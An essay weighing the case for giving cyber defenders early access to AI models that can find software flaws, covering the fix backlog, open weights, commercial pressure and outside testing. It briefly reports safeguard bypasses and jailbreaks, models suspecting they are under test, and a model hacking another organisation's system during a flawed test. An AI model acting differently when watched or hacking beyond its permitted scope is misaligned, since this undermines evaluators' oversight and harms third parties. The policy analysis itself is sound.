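The main argument for giving defenders a capable model early is that they can find and fix flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this case in August in *The Defender's Window*. He argued that companies have built up years of hidden flaws and forgotten permissions, which AI can now find cheaply, and that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so defenders have those few months to get ahead.

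Brockman used the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol to find and fix problems on his own website. It found 13 in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. Many were probably harmless on their own, and a hospital cannot let an AI agent change its systems as freely as he let one change a personal site. But the test showed that some defensive work needs no special access.

OpenAI has since warned more urgently, in *The defender's window is closing*, that agents can already run long hacking operations by misusing open-weight models. In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave a similar warning. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'Act now'* that they expected AI models specialised for cyberattacks within months and called for a response from the whole of society.

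As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers with a Mythos-class model would cause $20 million of harm a month, and a rival will release an equivalent model without safeguards in six months. Withholding the model until then would prevent $120 million of harm. If defenders use the time to fix 30% of the flaws that attackers would have exploited, and harm falls in proportion, the delay also prevents $6 million of harm a month afterwards. If they fix only 5%, it prevents $1 million a month. The lasting benefit therefore depends mostly on how many of these flaws defenders fix, which can't be determined from a list of newly found flaws.

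There is good evidence that defenders find more flaws with better models. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

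This work may never remove every flaw that attackers could find. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that each round with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox. But he also said Mythos 5.2 had found roughly twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI found its 81 serious flaws in the same browser after this work had gone on for months. A defender that checked its software thoroughly in April could therefore still be vulnerable to attackers using a model released in November. Defenders may need to search again with every new generation of models, which is an argument for giving them continuous early access rather than a single head start.

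Competitors have also caught up faster than Anthropic expected. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5. That model was about as good as Mythos at hacking in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and the institute's testers could bypass its safeguards. This supports the claim that withholding one model delays attackers only briefly, but a brief delay still helps a company that can install fixes in days.

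The last argument for release is that wide use reveals misuse and weak safeguards early. Anthropic's study of banned accounts would not have been possible if only vetted firms had used Claude. The company now keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but the government learned of a narrower one within three days of release. It was lucky that researchers reported this one, because criminals would have kept it to themselves. Developers learn a lot from wide release, but it also puts other people at risk of being hacked.

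### Why fixing is slower than finding

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. A message on Openwall's security mailing list records the figures from May (Openwall, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
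| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day during that period, and maintainers fixed about three a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws.

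By November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they have not yet reported, because nobody has had time to write them up.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Some of the flaws are minor, maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and many of the recent reports are still within the usual 90 days before details become public. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may describe flaws that do not exist. Other errors make the problem look smaller. The security firm VulnCheck found several cases in which a project seems to have released the fix before Anthropic reported the flaw, so not all the fixes resulted from Anthropic's work.

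Maintainers are often volunteers. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports. A report itself also creates some danger, since if it is stolen or leaked, others learn about a flaw that has no fix.

Attackers can also work backwards from a released fix to the flaw, as the attack system exploit_agent did, so each of the 629 fixes could help them break into organisations that haven't installed it. If the hospital's portal used one of these programs, its supplier would have to add the fix and the hospital would then have to install it, which often takes organisations weeks. Finding more flaws can therefore make organisations that are slow to install fixes less safe for a while, even if it makes the software safer in the long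 run.

Supporters of release answer that AI can also speed up the fixing of flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, was sceptical at first but later described some AI-written fixes as "pretty good", according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, experts from the security firm Trail of Bits check AI-discovered flaws and help maintainers write and test fixes.

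The strongest evidence for this answer comes from companies that fix their own code. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used an older Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws, about 100 a day. These flaws were probably easier to fix than many of the open-source ones, and the count comes from the company selling the product. Still, the contrast with three a day for open-source flaws suggests that staff and authority to change the code matter more than model quality. Giving a volunteer maintainer a better flaw-finding model without more help could make matters worse.

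### Who gets protected

Small organisations are in a weaker position than the companies that joined Glasswing. OpenAI acknowledges that many defenders of water, power and local government systems have few staff, small budgets and ageing equipment. It invites local governments, community banks and non-profits to register for help finding and fixing flaws. A clinic with no security staff may not know it needs to register, and would still have to find someone to act on the results.

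The Five Eyes warning makes this problem more serious, because a programme for 200 organisations is too small if the whole of society has to respond. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. It says it chose partners whose software many others rely on, and for most of them it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A fix in a widely used program also protects clinics outside Glasswing if they install it, but it doesn't help with badly configured systems or stolen passwords, which are common ways for attackers to get in.

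Adding organisations to the list also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder use its access. The chance of at least one leak per year is then about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). One organisation with weak security could matter more than the number of organisations. The extortionist described earlier, who stole an AI testing vendor's keys, shows that attackers do look for this route. But a developer can close a compromised account, so a leak does less lasting harm than theft of the weights.

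Another objection is that a few companies decide whose systems are protected. All of Glasswing's launch partners were American. Several of them sell security products, and two, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, specialise in them. Early access could help these companies protect their customers, but it also gives them an advantage over competitors. OpenAI refused to name its alpha testers, which makes its choices harder to judge, although attackers could use a published list to choose targets.

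Leaving the choice to a government doesn't solve this. When the American government controlled access to Mythos 5 in June, it restored access for selected American organisations first. A British hospital's software supplier would have had to wait, even though British officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

### The argument for open weights

That episode is also the best argument for open models. A defender who has downloaded the weights does not need a developer's approval and cannot lose the model because of an export order. A hospital could run an open model without sending patient data to another company. Small organisations can also use open models in countries that the American developers do not serve, and security researchers can study them without asking for special access.

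But attackers get the same benefits, and they don't have to wait for a volunteer to write a fix. The developer also can't cut them off, as the China-linked group VAPOR PANDA showed when it ran its attacks mainly on DeepSeek's open models. Brockman expected an open-weight model due at the end of August to make the threat significantly worse. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because open models compete with OpenAI's, but the VAPOR PANDA campaign supports his general concern.

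Supporters of open release can reply that one more open model changes little when similar ones are already available. This marginal risk argument is often right for models that trail the best closed ones, but it fails for a model that is clearly better at hacking than any other open model. A developer cannot recall published weights if it misjudges which case applies, so it needs stronger evidence before release than a developer that hosts its model. A reasonable compromise is to give defenders the closed model first and publish the weights only after they have had time to fix the vulnerabilities they find with it. But the backlog above suggests that these fixes would take longer than a few months.

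### Revenue, rivals and the promise to pause

Developers weigh commercial interests as well as risk when they make these decisions. Shao reports that the research firm Gartner expected companies to spend $51.3 billion on AI security in 2026, nearly double the previous year's total. OpenAI released four security models in 2026 and hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry, so when it warns of a closing window, it is also advertising a product. The warning may still be true, and the Five Eyes agencies, which have nothing to sell, gave much the same one.

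A company loses less money by restricting a model than by refusing to sell it. After their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants paid Anthropic $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, twice the price of the next best Claude model, according to Nolan (2026). By November, prices had fallen to $8 and $40 for both Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Lower prices help small defenders but also make misuse cheaper.

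Safety work also takes time and money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and says that securing its research systems was expensive and delayed its work. A competitor that skipped these steps could release a similar model sooner and more cheaply.

Anthropic once promised to accept such a disadvantage by pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies may lead the field.

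The argument has some force, since a pause by Anthropic would not have stopped Alibaba or OpenAI. But every developer can use it, and if they all do, none of them will pause. It also makes a company's safety depend on its opinion of its rivals, and it has reasons to judge them harshly. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview two months after the change, but that decision limited who could use a finished model, while the old promise covered training. Restricting customers' access does not prevent harm that a model causes before its release, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

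OpenAI's experience in August is some evidence that a company can withstand stopping alone. It paused part of its training, told the US government in advance that it would delay Astra, and still released the model within a month. But a pause of a few weeks is much easier to withstand than one of a year. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and limiting others, but that neither was stopping.

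Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that this caution will last. An Axios investigation, summarised by Business Today, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. It reported that some staff feared executives would put commercial interests first, and that some wanted to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow future releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold back models even at a commercial cost, and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Both replies are consistent with what the companies did in 2026, but neither commits them to making the same decisions in future.

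### Outside checks

The most common outside check is testing before release. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms all tested Fable 5's safeguards. The UK institute, the research organisation METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. These testers can warn a developer, but they can't forbid a release. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found the two new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to suspect they were in a test, which makes their behaviour in tests a less reliable guide to how they will act elsewhere.

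Outside testing can go wrong. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to a news report reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026).

Anthropic has made its record of discovered flaws partly checkable. For each flaw, it publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from the details, and releases the details later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the details since publishing it. The method cannot reveal a flaw that Anthropic never listed. VulnCheck also complained that the company did not update the list in its first three weeks.

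Governments have more power but have used it crudely. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the June order an escalation in the use of export controls. Officials gave Anthropic no specifics in writing and issued the order after the model was already on sale. Anthropic says it supports letting the government block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. By August, some members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but OpenAI's notice to the White House about Astra that month was still voluntary.
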